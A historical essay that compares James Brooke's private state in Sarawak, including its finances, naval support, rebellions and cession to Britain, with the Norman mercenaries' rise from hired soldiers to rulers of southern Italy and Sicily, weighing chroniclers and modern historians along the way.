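Iban war parties did the work of a standing army. Pringle (1970), in *Rajahs and Rebels*, found that the Brookes called out unpaid Iban warriors and let them keep the heads of the enemies they killed. Thousands might join an expedition, usually against other Ibans who had rebelled or settled beyond the limits the rajah set. The practice was established by 1857, and the last expedition of this kind took place in 1935.

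This policy gave a poor government a large army at almost no cost. It also contradicted one of Brooke's declared aims, suppressing head-hunting. Baring-Gould and Bampfylde say he soon achieved this among the Dayaks of the original province, but Pringle's evidence shows that the government went on licensing head-hunting elsewhere. Pringle judged that the policy left the Ibans almost addicted to lethal divisions among themselves, which weakened them politically long after the Brookes had gone.

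### Antimony and opium

In 1842 a Singapore newspaper doubted that Brooke, as a private gentleman, had enough money for the venture, and it was right. He relied at first on antimony, then added an opium monopoly and a small rice tax on the Dayaks. In 1843 he considered floating a public company with capital of £300,000 to £500,000, but came to fear that investors would exploit the country.

In 1846 Brooke arranged to lease the antimony and opium monopolies to a London firm for £2,500 a year. Irwin records that the firm went bankrupt in the commercial crisis of 1847–48 and cost him nearly £10,000, a third of his inheritance. He then leased the mines to another company and put one of his own staff in charge of the opium. Revenue did not cover expenses until after 1850, when large numbers of Chinese arrived from Dutch Borneo, and it fell short again after the war of 1857.

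### The Royal Navy

Brooke needed the Royal Navy to subdue the coast, because his schooner and Malay allies were not enough. In 1843 he met Henry Keppel, captain of HMS *Dido*, who attacked the Ibans of the Saribas river that year and those of the Skrang in 1844. Both groups raided by sea and were obstacles to Brooke's authority.

The navy also changed Brooke's legal position. Hasim had returned to Brunei, where his rivals at court had him and his brothers killed. In July 1846 Admiral Thomas Cochrane captured the sultan's capital, and Brooke was there to arrange matters afterwards. On 2 August the sultan signed a new deed, which gave Brooke Sarawak to rule as he wished and dropped the annual tribute, keeping only a payment of $4,000 on the death of Brooke or of his heirs. The navy's attack had therefore made Brooke independent in practice, although the British government did not notice the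 change in the deed until 1852.

In 1847 Britain knighted Brooke and made him consul in Brunei and governor of Labuan, an island colony off the coast. He used these offices to protect his own position. When the sultan granted Robert Burns, a grandson of the poet, an antimony concession on the Bintulu river, Brooke wrote to the chiefs there advising them to expel any Englishman who behaved as Burns had. An East India Company steamer delivered the letter. Bintulu was outside Sarawak, and Brooke himself had negotiated the treaty that entitled British subjects to trade there.

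The largest action came at Beting Marau on the night of 31 July 1849. Brooke and Commander Farquhar of HMS *Albatross*, with seventy native boats and 2,500 Dayaks, ambushed a Saribas fleet returning from a raid. They destroyed 88 boats. About 300 of the raiders died in the fighting and another 500 afterwards, in the jungle or at home. The steamer *Nemesis* drove through the crowded boats and crushed men in its paddle-wheels. Brooke's side lost two men, both native auxiliaries.

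An Act of 1825 entitled naval crews to £20 for each pirate killed or captured and £5 for each one who escaped. Farquhar's force claimed for 500 pirates "destroyed" and 2,140 dispersed, and received £20,700, of which Farquhar's share was £2,757. Brooke received none of the money, but when the navy billed Parliament £100,000 for such bounties for the year, radical members blamed him because his policy had made the claims possible. Parliament had already replaced the Act with a less generous one early in 1850.

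Joseph Hume, a radical MP, argued that the dead had been fighting local wars and were not pirates. Irwin calls this absurd, because the Saribas raided for hundreds of miles and attacked Malays, Chinese and Dayaks alike. Pringle, in *Sarawak*, is more suspicious of the word, and writes that warships and Crown appointments enabled Brooke to survive against local enemies "whom he inevitably called pirates". The two views are compatible, since many of these men did prey on shipping, but Brooke's Dayak allies behaved similarly, and he had good reason to call his enemies pirates because doing so helped him get the navy's support.

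Irwin also says that the Saribas gave up piracy after 1849 for trade and farming. That may be true of the coast, but the war continued inland. An Iban leader named Rentap held a stockade on Mount Sadok against expeditions in 1857 and 1858, and his men shouted after the retreating attackers that they could bring all their guns from England. In October 1861 Charles Brooke had sixty men haul a cannon up the mountain with ropes. It fired seventeen rounds before the carriage broke, opening gaps in the wall, and Rentap escaped down the other side. Many of his followers had already deserted him. Ooi (2005), in *Brooke Rebels or Iban Nationalists?*, notes that the government labelled such men rebels for refusing to accept its rule. The label fits Rentap poorly, because the government had not yet conquered him.

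### The inquiry of 1854

Hume relied largely on information from Henry Wise, Brooke's former London agent. Wise had hoped to make a fortune from Borneo and broke with Brooke over money and coal. The Commons rejected Hume's demands for an inquiry by 169 votes to 29 in 1850 and by 230 to 19 in 1851. A new government granted an inquiry in 1853, partly because ministers wanted to know whether a British subject and official could also be an independent prince.

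Two commissioners, Prinsep and Devereux, sat in Singapore from September to November 1854. They cleared Brooke of trading while in office and agreed that the Saribas and Skrang were pirates. Devereux thought their punishment just, but Prinsep did not want a man who fought alongside "savage allies" to be able to summon the navy. Prinsep considered Brooke a loosely bound vassal of the sultan of Brunei, while Devereux thought Sarawak independent but doubted that a British subject could be its sovereign.

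Both held that Brooke could not combine his position in Sarawak with Crown office, but he had already resigned his posts. The more serious damage was in Sarawak, where Irwin believes the sight of Britain interrogating the rajah lowered his standing with his subjects.

### The miners' rising of 1857

About 4,000 Chinese lived in Sarawak by 1857, most of them in the gold-mining district around Bau, upriver from Kuching. The miners belonged to a *kongsi*, a company that ran the mines and had considerable authority over its members. In 1852 they prevented an officer from arresting one of them, and Charles Brooke marched in with an armed force. The government then made the miners build a fort for watching them and pay its garrison. In January 1857 it fined the *kongsi* £150 for smuggling opium.

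Baring-Gould and Bampfylde blame a secret society and the Singapore inquiry, which they say convinced the miners that Britain would not defend the rajah. The inquiry may well have encouraged the miners, but this explanation is convenient for the Brookes. Opium was one of the government's main sources of revenue, and the fine came only a month before the attack, so a quarrel over taxes and self-government was probably at least as important.

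On the night of 18 February the miners came down the river and took Kuching. They meant to kill the rajah and his officers and spare the other Europeans. Brooke escaped across a creek, and the miners killed one of his young officers, mistaking him for the rajah. They set up a provisional government, withdrew upriver, then came back and burned the Malay quarter. Brooke was without his capital for several days, and he had no force that could retake it without help.

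Three groups saved the rajah. Kuching's Malays, among them Patinggi Ali's son Muhammad Lana, kept fighting from their boats. Charles Brooke brought Skrang Ibans, whom Keppel had attacked thirteen years earlier. The Borneo Company's steamer, the *Sir James Brooke*, arrived with guns and allowed the rajah to drive the miners out of the town. The Ibans and Malays then pursued them over the border into Dutch territory.

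Friends of Brooke had helped to found the Borneo Company, a British firm, less than a year before, to develop the country and support him. The steamer's part in the rescue shows how much private backers in Britain could do when their government held back. The rescue also supports J. H. Walker's emphasis on local alliances, but within limits. Walker acknowledges these limits in the title of his chapter on the Chinese, "Chinese power and the failure of prowess", which is listed in the table of contents on Routledge's page for the book. Brooke's personal standing with Malays and Dayaks counted for little among the Chinese miners, who had their own leaders and courts.

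### Debt and recognition

The rising left the state in debt. The Borneo Company gave £1,000 to a relief fund and lent Brooke money to run the government, but later pressed for repayment. Angela Burdett-Coutts, a banking heiress and one of the richest women in England, lent him the money to repay the company. She also financed a steamer, the *Rainbow*, which destroyed a pirate fleet off Bintulu in 1862 and made the coast safe for trade. The company stayed but made no overall profit from Sarawak until 1898, so its shareholders subsidised the state for four decades out of earnings elsewhere.

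Brooke had wanted Britain to take Sarawak as a colony or protectorate almost from the beginning, but ministers refused. Wright quotes a Foreign Office official as explaining that the arrangement would be inconvenient, the country was not valuable enough, and Brooke's title was not "sufficiently clear". Brooke grew bitter, threatened to sell Sarawak to Belgium or France, and broke off relations in 1859. The foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, replied that Sarawak's people were welcome to any independence they could achieve, but that a British subject could not throw off his allegiance when he pleased.

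The United States recognised Sarawak in about 1850, well before Britain did. In August 1863 the British cabinet agreed to appoint a consul there, "the most direct and least formal method" of recognising it as independent. But officials told the consul to get his acceptance from the "local authorities", not from a sovereign. That left enough doubt for a senior Foreign Office official to write in 1877 that Britain had never recognised the rajah as a ruling prince.

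The vagueness suited the British government. Brooke's friend John Abel Smith, an MP, complained in 1866 that ministers would do nothing for Brooke as long as he governed "so well and cheaply for them".

### Charles Brooke and the shrinking of Brunei

James had no legitimate children, and his first heir was his elder nephew, Brooke Brooke. In 1863, while James was in England, the nephew protested against his uncle's plans for Sarawak and claimed the government for himself. James came back, disinherited him and chose the younger nephew, Charles, who became rajah when James died in 1868. Charles had spent sixteen years on the rivers and the Iban leaders knew him, which helped Sarawak survive a quarrel that might have split a mercenary band.

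Charles ruled until 1917. Revenue rose almost twelvefold, from $122,842 in 1870 to $413,113 in 1890 and $1,441,195 in 1907, according to Baring-Gould and Bampfylde. The government ran a small deficit in 1870 and surpluses in the later years they list. Keppel thought Kuching had grown from about 800 people in the early 1840s to 20,000 by 1867. History Reclaimed puts the population of the whole state at about half a million, which fits the dynasty's last years better than its first.

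Much of Sarawak's new territory came from Brunei. James extended the border to Kidurong Point in 1861, and Charles added the Baram district in the early 1880s, Limbang in 1890 and Lawas in 1905. By then the state was nearly as large as England and surrounded what was left of the sultanate.

These later cessions brought new annual payments to Brunei, the overlord that had granted the first Brooke his title, and the Sarawak government sometimes withheld money to put pressure on the sultan. In 1867, according to Irwin (1955), the sultan sent letters with his seal higher on the page than usual. Sarawak's General Council took this as an insult, "fined" him $4,000 and paid only a third of the tribute due that year. In 1876 Charles withheld another $3,805.

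Charles's annexation of Limbang in 1890 was the most blatant case. The district's people had rebelled against Brunei and raised the Sarawak flag, but the sultan never accepted the loss. Britain had made both Brunei and Sarawak protectorates in 1888 and could have stopped Charles, but the Foreign Office approved.

Britain established the protectorate mainly out of concern for the sea route to China rather than for the Brookes. French, German and American interest in the region worried ministers, and a consul and a small island colony no longer seemed enough to keep rivals out. Charles kept control of internal affairs, and London still refused to spend money on them.

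### Was it a private state?

Steven Runciman's *The White Rajahs* (1960) is the classic history of the family. Its blurb, reproduced by Borneo History (2014), credits three generations of Brookes with "human sympathy, selflessness and a high integrity", but a reviewer at British Empire says that Runciman also covers the local peoples more fully than most. Pringle gives more weight to force, first from the navy and later from Iban levies. J. H. Walker argues that the state's founding owed more to Bornean politics than to the British Empire.

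Steven Press's *Rogue Empires* approaches the subject through international law. According to Stanford FSI's summary of the book, Brooke bought a kingdom in the 1840s and gave others the idea of acquiring sovereignty by private contract. Speculators in Africa copied him, signing agreements with local rulers and claiming to own and govern the land. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, King Leopold of Belgium and the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck adopted the method. The Toynbee Prize Foundation reports that Press counts Brooke among the "disreputable types" who started such ventures, a very different view from the one in Runciman's blurb.

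On paper, Brooke bought the government of Sarawak in 1841 with a promise of annual payments, but force also played a part. Hasim signed with the *Royalist*'s guns loaded, and the sultan gave up the tribute after a British squadron had taken his capital. Later speculators could copy the contract even if they had no friendly navy and no province whose rebels wanted them.

No British minister ran Sarawak and no British grant paid for it. Its security depended much more on Britain, at least until the early 1850s. In those years Brooke held Crown office and British warships defeated his strongest enemies. In 1857, however, local allies and a commercial steamer kept him in power. Pringle therefore seems right about the first decade, while the coalition Walker describes better explains why the regime survived once the navy had become less willing to help.

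### The last rajah

Charles's son Vyner succeeded him in 1917. The Depression brought hardship to the upriver Ibans, many of whom now depended on rubber, and a man named Asun led a revolt. Pringle's *Iban Rebellion 1930's* describes him as a former headman whom the regime had appointed to represent it, so the old system of local partners was still turning some of the regime's own officials into enemies.

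In September 1941, the centenary of Brooke rule, Vyner gave up his absolute powers under a new constitution. Three months later Japanese troops took Kuching. Vyner was in Australia, and his government could defend the country only with what Britain had sent. The Japanese interned most of his European officers and held Sarawak until 1945.

After the war, Vyner decided to cede the state to Britain. He was in his seventies, had no son, and had quarrelled over the succession with his nephew Anthony Brooke, whom he had repeatedly made heir and then removed. Sarawak also lacked the money to rebuild. In May 1946 the state council passed the cession bill by 19 votes to 16. The bill passed only with the votes of European members, as most of the native members who voted opposed it. Sarawak became a Crown colony on 1 July.

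Many Malays regarded the transfer as a breach of the new constitution, which had promised them eventual self-government. Anthony Brooke campaigned against it from abroad, and more than 300 Malay teachers and officials resigned in 1947 rather than obey an order not to oppose the new government. In December 1949 a young Malay stabbed the British governor, Duncan Stewart, who died a week later. British Empire's *James Brooke of Sarawak* attributes the killing to a pro-rajah group. Sarawak remained a British colony until it joined Malaysia in 1963.

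## Norman mercenaries in southern Italy and Sicily

James Brooke had a title little more than two years after he reached Borneo, and spent the following decades finding the means to keep it. The Normans in southern Italy built up their military power first. Their first bands were fighting there for pay by about 1017, and one of their leaders acquired a town in 1030. By the time a pope first made a Norman a duke, in 1059, they had beaten several Byzantine armies and a papal one.

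Around 1000, several rival powers ruled southern Italy. Lombard princes, descended from sixth-century invaders, governed Capua, Benevento and Salerno. The Byzantine empire, the Greek-speaking continuation of Rome, held Apulia and Calabria, roughly the heel and toe of the peninsula. Naples, Amalfi and Gaeta were small coastal duchies. Muslim emirs ruled Sicily and raided the mainland. These powers fought one another constantly and hired outsiders to help, making the region a "breeding ground" for Norman mercenaries (Fernández Aceves 2025, *The Re-Arrangement of the Nobility Under the Hauteville Monarchy*).

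### Three chroniclers and the first arrivals

Three writers tell most of the story, and each had a reason to please the Normans. Amatus, a monk of Montecassino, finished his history in about 1080 and dedicated it to his abbot, Desiderius, who was close to the Norman rulers. William of Apulia addressed *The Deeds of Robert Guiscard*, a Latin poem of 1096–99 about the first Norman duke, to the duke's son. Geoffrey Malaterra wrote *The Deeds of Count Roger of Sicily* at the request of Roger, Guiscard's youngest brother. *The Normans in the Mediterranean*, a French online history by Mondes normands, finds that Malaterra's whole work reflects the conquerors' taste and their need for propaganda.

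The chroniclers disagree about how the Normans came to southern Italy. Amatus begins with Norman pilgrims to Jerusalem who rescued Salerno when Muslims threatened it. William says the pilgrims were visiting the shrine of St Michael on Monte Gargano, in Apulia, when they met a man in Greek dress named Melus, a Lombard noble from Bari whom the Byzantines had driven out. Melus told them he could easily return home with the help of a few Norman soldiers, and the pilgrims went back to Normandy and recruited their relatives. Amatus also tells a less pious story, in which the ruler of Normandy exiled Gilbert Buatère for a killing, and Gilbert and his four brothers joined Melus at Capua. Malaterra omits these stories and starts with his patron's family.

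None of these versions is reliable in detail. Amatus and William wrote some sixty and eighty years later, and each set the first meeting in the part of Italy he cared about most. Amatus was probably born in Salerno, and William wrote from an Apulian point of view. The exile story reflects badly on the Normans, which is a reason to believe it, but Amatus seems to have compressed twenty or thirty years of events into one episode. His Latin text survives only in a fourteenth-century French translation, which *Mondes normands* calls poor. Pfeifer (2025), in *1064*, a study of one passage in the text, is less pessimistic, because a later version of Montecassino's own chronicle reused parts of the Latin and can be used to check the translation.

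Amatus and William agree that the early Normans fought for Melus against the Byzantines, and neither describes the ruler of Normandy as sending them.

### From wages to land

In October 1018 the Byzantines crushed Melus's army near Cannae. Melus went to Germany for help and died there, leaving his Normans without an employer. According to William, they wandered through Campania, afraid to camp anywhere for long, until they found work in a quarrel among the Lombards. They attached themselves to the prince of Capua, then the strongest ruler in the area, and left him whenever someone else paid better.

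William writes that the Normans never wanted any Lombard to win completely, so they helped first one side and then the other to keep anyone from being ruined. He knew how the story ended, so he may have read a strategy into a series of separate bargains. But the effect was probably as he describes it. The wars went on, and each employer had to outbid the last.

In 1030 Duke Sergius IV of Naples gave the Norman leader, Rainulf, the town of Aversa and the land around it as a county. William of Apulia does not mention the duke and praises Rainulf for choosing a fertile site. Aversa gave the Normans their own walled town and an income that continued between wars. Rainulf immediately sent envoys to Normandy, where their promises of wealth to the poor and more wealth to the rich attracted recruits from both groups.

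The sons of Tancred of Hauteville were among those who followed. Tancred was a knight with one village and, by Malaterra's count, twelve sons from two marriages. The sons saw that the inheritance would not support them all, so the eldest brothers left first. They served the prince of Capua for pay, found him stingy, and went over to his enemy Guaimar, prince of Salerno. Guaimar's advisers warned him that such capable men might one day take his principality. Guaimar was too afraid of them to dismiss them openly, so he gladly lent them to the Byzantines for an invasion of Muslim Sicily, which began in 1038.

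The expedition ended in a quarrel over booty. The Normans' spokesman, an Italian named Arduin who knew Greek, complained to the Byzantine commander, who had him flogged. Malaterra identifies the commander as George Maniakes, while William of Apulia says he was Michael Dokeianos. Arduin then went to Aversa and urged the Normans to take Apulia for themselves while the main Byzantine army was still in Sicily.

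The Normans elected twelve counts and shared out the lands they expected to win before fighting any battles. In 1041 they occupied the hill town of Melfi and beat the Byzantines three times within the year. Each count received a house and a square in Melfi, and they held the town in common as their base.

The other Normans soon refused to obey the counts they had elected, and twice in two years they chose an Italian as their leader. William of Apulia suspects that the first, Atenulf of Benevento, paid them for the honour. The second, Melus's son Argyros, soon went over to the Byzantine emperor. The Normans then acclaimed Guaimar duke of Apulia and Calabria, and he recognised the eldest Hauteville, William Iron Arm, as a count. In 1047 the western emperor, Henry III, confirmed the title of Drogo, Iron Arm's brother and successor.

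The Byzantine emperor, Constantine IX, sent Argyros back to Italy to offer the Norman counts gold, silver and fine robes if they would cross the Adriatic and fight the Turks on his eastern frontier. Twenty years earlier they might have gone, but according to William they now answered that they would not leave Apulia until they had conquered it, unless a stronger army drove them out.

### The battle of Civitate

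Many Apulians wanted that. Their new lords lived by raiding, cut down vines and olive trees, and demanded tribute from towns that already had rulers. In 1051 one of Drogo's sworn companions stabbed him as he entered a church. According to Malaterra, the murder was part of a plot to kill every Norman in Apulia on the same day, and many others died. Drogo's brother Humphrey took over, captured the place where Drogo had died, and tortured the killers to death.

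The Apulians also appealed to Pope Leo IX, who marched south in 1053 with Italian contingents and a body of Germans. The Normans asked for terms, offering to become the pope's vassals and hold their conquests from him. William of Apulia says the tall, long-haired Germans laughed at the short Normans and told Leo to order them out of Italy, and that Leo could not change his soldiers' minds.

The armies met near Civitate, in northern Apulia, on 18 June. William counts almost 3,000 Norman horsemen and a few infantry. The local towns had refused food to the Normans, who had been without bread for three days. On the papal side, William counts only the 700 Swabians from Germany and says he cannot number the Italians. Modern estimates put the pope's whole army at about 6,000.

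Richard, count of Aversa, charged the Italians, who had not formed a proper line, and they ran. The Swabians dismounted and fought on with long swords against Humphrey and his half-brother Robert Guiscard ("the cunning"). Richard's horsemen then returned from chasing the Italians and surrounded the Swabians. None of the Swabians survived, according to William. The people of Civitate would not protect the pope, and the Normans captured him.

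Leo's captors knelt and asked for his blessing. They had wanted his approval before the battle and still wanted it afterwards, when they could have dictated almost anything else to him. Malaterra claims that Leo then granted them everything they held or might yet win in Calabria and Sicily, as a hereditary fief of St Peter. William reports only a blessing and tears for the dead. William's account is more believable, because the papacy remained hostile to the Normans for several years, which would be odd if Leo had just made them his vassals.

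### Guiscard in Calabria

Robert Guiscard came to Italy after his elder brothers had taken the best land, and Drogo gave him a fort in Calabria from which to conquer the rest. His steward once told him there was no food for the next day and no money to buy any. Robert had some sixty men who knew the country, whom Malaterra calls Slavs. He joined them on a night raid, disguised in their ragged clothes. Another time he arranged to talk alone with Peter, the richest citizen of Bisignano, in an open field, then picked him up and carried him off for ransom.

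Guiscard paid his followers from such robbery, and his repeated raids wore the towns down. Bisignano, Cosenza and Martirano eventually agreed to give him tribute and service, but kept their own fortifications. This arrangement spared Guiscard from having to garrison the towns and their citizens from having to live with Norman soldiers.

Guiscard's youngest brother, Roger, joined him in about 1057 and was soon just as poor. Malaterra records, on Roger's own instructions, that the future count of Sicily lived off what his squires stole and planned a horse robbery himself. After a quarrel with Guiscard, Roger robbed a party of merchants from Amalfi and used the proceeds to hire a hundred knights, with whom he raided his brother's land. In 1058 the Calabrians took advantage of the quarrel. They stopped paying tribute and killed the garrison of sixty Normans at Neocastro. Guiscard won Roger back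 by promising him half of Calabria.

The family therefore nearly lost the province through its own rivalries. But its size was also a great advantage, because William Iron Arm, Drogo and Humphrey all died within about eleven years, and each time the next brother took over before the conquest could collapse. When Humphrey died in 1057, Guiscard took the inheritance himself, although he had promised to protect Humphrey's young son.

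### The oath of 1059

In August 1059 Pope Nicholas II held a council at Melfi, where the twelve counts had divided Apulia. He invested Guiscard as duke of Apulia and Calabria, and Guiscard swore fealty to him. Earlier that year the papacy had recognised Richard of Aversa as prince of Capua, which he had taken from its Lombard rulers. These decisions reversed the policy that had led Leo to Civitate. Desiderius of Montecassino, the abbot for whom Amatus later wrote, helped to arrange the change.

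Nicholas gave away very little, since he controlled none of the land and Muslims still held Sicily, which Mondes normands says he also promised to the Normans. In exchange he got the armed support of the men who had destroyed the last papal army. The eighteenth-century historian Gibbon writes that the Normans agreed somewhat later to pay the papacy a rent of twelve pence on every ploughland, and that the kingdom of Naples remained a papal fief for more than seven hundred years. The pope also strengthened his position against the western emperor, who claimed to be overlord of the same region, and invested Guiscard with a banner, as emperors did. He also used the council to attack clerical marriage, which was common in the south, before a hundred bishops and abbots.

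Guiscard already held the land, but he gained rank. He had been the most powerful of a dozen counts whose predecessors had started as equals, and now he was the only one among them whom a pope had recognized as duke. Mondes normands suggests that he also wanted moral authority for further conquests. He went straight back to the siege of Cariati, in Calabria. Its people surrendered and became the first Calabrians to address him as duke.

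Guiscard's title did not make the other counts obey him. They resented his promotion and plotted to kill him, with Humphrey's disinherited son among the leaders, and in 1067 they rebelled. Guiscard captured some, exiled others and bribed the keeper of one fortress to let him in. The oath probably helped him more with outsiders, who had less reason to remember that he had once stolen cattle.

Malaterra doesn't mention Nicholas in his account of the ducal title. He has Guiscard become duke in triumph after capturing Reggio, the last great Byzantine city in Calabria. Earlier, he dates the papal grant to 1053 and describes it as made to the Normans in general. That version suited Count Roger because it gave him a right to Sicily that did not depend on his brother Guiscard.

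### Bari, Messina and Palermo

The Byzantines still held Bari, the richest port in Apulia. Guiscard began besieging it in August 1068. He closed the land side with his army and the sea with a chain of ships, many of them Calabrian. According to William, the Normans had known nothing about naval warfare before this. The siege lasted almost three years. A relief fleet sailed under Joscelin, a Norman who had plotted against Guiscard and fled to Constantinople. Roger intercepted it at night and captured him. The city surrendered in April 1071. Guiscard gave the citizens back much of the property they had lost and freed them from tribute to the surrounding Normans. He then took them to fight in Sicily.

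Roger had been at war in Sicily for ten years by then. The Normans had come by invitation, as they had on the mainland. Ibn al-Thumna, an emir who had lost a war with his rival Ibn al-Hawwas, came to Reggio early in 1061 and urged Roger to invade. He served the Normans as a guide and ally, and kept fighting the other emirs for Roger while the Normans went home for the winter. Roger took Messina in the spring of 1061 with about 300 knights, who crossed the strait at night while the enemy fleet was watching Guiscard's camp.

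Greek Christians in north-east Sicily welcomed the Norman invaders with gifts, but according to Malaterra's second book the welcome lasted about a year. Roger lodged his knights in private houses at Troina, his base in the mountains, and the Greek householders feared for their wives and daughters. When he was away, the Greeks attacked the few soldiers he had left behind, and thousands of Muslims from nearby forts came to help them. The Normans held the top of the town for four months, during which Roger and his young wife, Judith, shared one cloak. He won only because the besiegers drank heavily to keep warm in the winter and neglected their watch.

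Palermo, the largest city in Sicily, fell in January 1072, though Malaterra dates it to 1071. Roger's assault on one side drew off the defenders, and Guiscard's men climbed an unguarded stretch of wall on the other. The Normans took the outer city, and the next morning the city's leaders came out to negotiate. According to Malaterra, they offered to serve and pay tribute if the Normans did not force them to give up Islam or burden them with new and unjust laws. William says they surrendered unconditionally and asked only for their lives. Malaterra's version is more likely, because his patron, Roger, governed these people and would have known what he had promised them. Both agree that the Normans turned the main mosque into a church. Guiscard kept the city and gave Roger most of the rest of Sicily. Roger finished the conquest nearly twenty years later, when Noto surrendered in 1091.

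### How large were the armies?

The chroniclers' figures for the Normans themselves are plausible. Those for their enemies mostly are not.

| Battle | Source | Normans | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivento, 1041 | William of Apulia | 700 knights, 500 infantry | "many" |
| Olivento, 1041 | Malaterra | 500 knights | nearly 60,000 |
| Civitate, 1053 | William of Apulia | almost 3,000 horsemen, a few infantry | 700 Swabians and uncounted Italians |
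| Castrogiovanni, 1061 | Malaterra | 700 | 15,000 |
| Cerami, 1063 | Malaterra | 136 knights | 3,000 horsemen and countless infantry |

Malaterra's account of the battle of Cerami, near Troina, shows how he worked. In it, Roger's nephew Serlo routs the enemy with thirty-six knights before Roger arrives with a hundred more. St George then appears on a white horse, and the Normans kill about 15,000 men, or 110 for each knight. The next day they attack another 20,000 who have fled to the hills. Roger sent the pope four captured camels, and the pope sent back a banner and absolution for the repentant.

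The Normans did win at Cerami, but Malaterra counts only their knights. Holmes, in *The Battle of Cerami and the Norman Conquest of Sicily*, adds 500 infantry, which makes Roger's force nearly five times as large as Malaterra's count. Malaterra wanted the odds to look impossible because he was presenting the war as God's work. His account is hard to correct because he is the only detailed source for the war, as *The Norman Invasion of Sicily, 1061-1072* (2013) notes.

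Even with generous allowances, these armies were small. Roger conquered Sicily with a few hundred knights at a time, and the largest Norman force in the table, at Civitate, numbered about 3,000. That battle is the best guide to total Norman strength, because the Normans' survival depended on it and counts from both Aversa and Apulia brought everyone they could. Some of the 3,000 were not Normans, since Guiscard led men from Calabria and another count commanded Beneventans.

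### Ruling as a minority

The conquerors remained "only a minority" in the society they had invaded, according to Routledge's description of a volume of essays by the historian Graham Loud, who translated both William and Malaterra. In one essay, Loud considers whether the *gens Normannorum*, the Norman people of the chronicles, was a myth or a reality.

Malaterra writes that a great crowd of the Hauteville brothers' relatives and countrymen followed them to Italy, along with people from the regions around Normandy. William says that the early bands accepted any local criminal who fled to them, and taught these recruits their language and customs until they seemed a single people. Being "Norman" was therefore partly an occupation that outsiders could join. Most of the leaders clearly did come from Normandy, though. Migrants kept arriving for decades, drawn by the horses, weapons and land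 that the Hautevilles gave away, and none of the original bands could have taken half of Italy without these newcomers.

Marriage connected the newcomers to the families they were displacing. In 1058 Guiscard put aside his first wife, Alberada, on the grounds that they were too closely related, and married Sikelgaita, the daughter of Guaimar of Salerno. Her brother Gisulf, now prince, hesitated because he thought Normans barbarous and cruel. According to Malaterra, Guiscard had promised to destroy two castles that another Hauteville had built on Gisulf's land. William says that after the wedding, Lombards whom Guiscard had once had to force into service gave him the obedience they had owed to his wife's ancestors. When Gisulf harassed Amalfi, which paid Guiscard tribute, Guiscard besieged Salerno for eight months and took it from him despite the marriage.

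Most subjects paid to keep their own law, religion and officials. Guiscard left a knight in charge of Palermo with the Arabic title of emir. In Calabria he governed partly through Greeks, sometimes unwisely. His Greek governor at Stilo had a noblewoman beaten to find out where she kept a golden hen and chicks. Her grandson then led a rising in which the townspeople killed the governor. Malaterra blames the revolt for nearly six years of trouble in Calabria and presents it as a warning to rulers about their servants.

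Roger I's son, Roger II, took this way of governing much further. His chief minister for many years was George of Antioch, a Greek-speaking Christian who had worked for a Muslim ruler in North Africa. Roger's clerks wrote in Latin, Greek and Arabic, and kept Arabic registers of land and peasants. Muslims paid a tax on their religion, as Christians had under Muslim rule, so the treasury gained from tolerating them and would have lost money if they had converted. Muslims and Greeks also fought in the kings' armies and fleets.

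The Normans therefore ruled a divided population through a mixed court. Drell (1999), in *Cultural syncretism and ethnic identity*, argues that people in Roger II's kingdom kept strong ethnic identities despite its mix of Arab, Greek and Latin styles. This division limited the danger to the dynasty, since subjects who did not think of themselves as one people were unlikely to rebel together.

### Roussel de Bailleul

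At Cerami, a knight named Roussel de Bailleul told Roger that he would never help him again unless Roger attacked. A few years later Roussel took Byzantine pay to fight the Turks in Anatolia, now the Asian part of Turkey. The counts of Apulia had refused the same kind of offer. In 1071 the Turks captured the emperor, Romanos IV, at the battle of Manzikert. They let him go, but his stepsons' party in Constantinople had him blinded, and the government of Anatolia began to collapse.

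In 1073 Roussel deserted a Byzantine army with his western horsemen and started seizing towns and collecting taxes for himself. The emperor's uncle, John Doukas, marched against him, and they fought at the Zompos bridge, on the Sangarios river, in 1073 or 1074. Roussel had about 3,000 men and Doukas perhaps 12,000, but Roussel won and took Doukas prisoner.

Roussel then proclaimed his prisoner emperor and advanced towards Constantinople. The government hired a Turkish army, which defeated and captured them both. Roussel's wife ransomed him, and he set himself up again around Amaseia, in the north. The government next sent the future emperor Alexios Komnenos, who had too few soldiers to defeat Roussel and paid another Turkish leader to seize him. The government later released Roussel to fight a rebel, but he changed sides once more. He died in 1077 or, according to Pfeifer, 1078.

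He had support in Amaseia, whose people he had protected from Turkish raids. They objected so strongly to his arrest that Alexios pretended to have blinded him, so that they would give up hope of getting him back. Like the Hautevilles, he had also beaten a larger army.

The biggest difference was probably that the Byzantines could hire Turks against Roussel. They had little army of their own, but the Turks were nearby, numerous and willing to take money to remove a man they already wanted gone. The Normans' enemies in Italy had no comparable force of horsemen nearby that they could hire repeatedly. The pope had brought a few hundred Swabians over the Alps, and none were left after Civitate.

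Roussel was also much more isolated than the Normans in Italy. Reinforcements from Normandy had farther to travel, he had no Aversa where he could settle them, and he had no brother to take command when he was captured. He also had only a few years, and he challenged the emperor almost at once. In Italy, eleven years passed between the grant of Aversa to Rainulf and the attack on Apulia, during which the Normans were a nuisance to their neighbours but not yet a threat to the empire.

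### The kingdom and its end

Guiscard died in 1085 while attacking the Byzantine empire from the west. Roger Borsa, his son by Sikelgaita, inherited the duchy. He faced a series of revolts and had to give his uncle Roger a larger share of Calabria and Sicily in return for help. Roger Borsa's son William, the next duke, died childless in 1127. Roger II, by then count of Sicily, claimed the mainland too, and was crowned king in Palermo on Christmas Day 1130.

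Roger had obtained the crown from Anacletus II, one of two rival popes then competing for support. The other, Innocent II, outlived Anacletus and led an army south in 1139. Roger's men captured him, and he confirmed Roger's title, much as Leo had blessed his captors after Civitate. The new monarchy then reorganised its nobles into counties, as Fernández Aceves describes, so the descendants of men who had elected their own leaders now held their positions under a king.

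How Norman this kingdom was is debatable. *Modern Study of the Norman Kingdom of Sicily* (Matthew, 1992) treats "Norman" as a convenient label. Roger II's father left Normandy some forty years before Roger was born and died when Roger was a small child, and his mother, Adelaide, was from northern Italy. In Greek titles translated in Peters-Custot's *How »Byzantine« was the Hauteville King of Sicily?*, Roger called himself a pious and powerful king and protector of the Christians. A mosaic in Palermo shows Christ crowning him. But Matthew adds that Roger was proud of his Norman ancestry and knew that he owed his kingdom to the Normans who had come before him.

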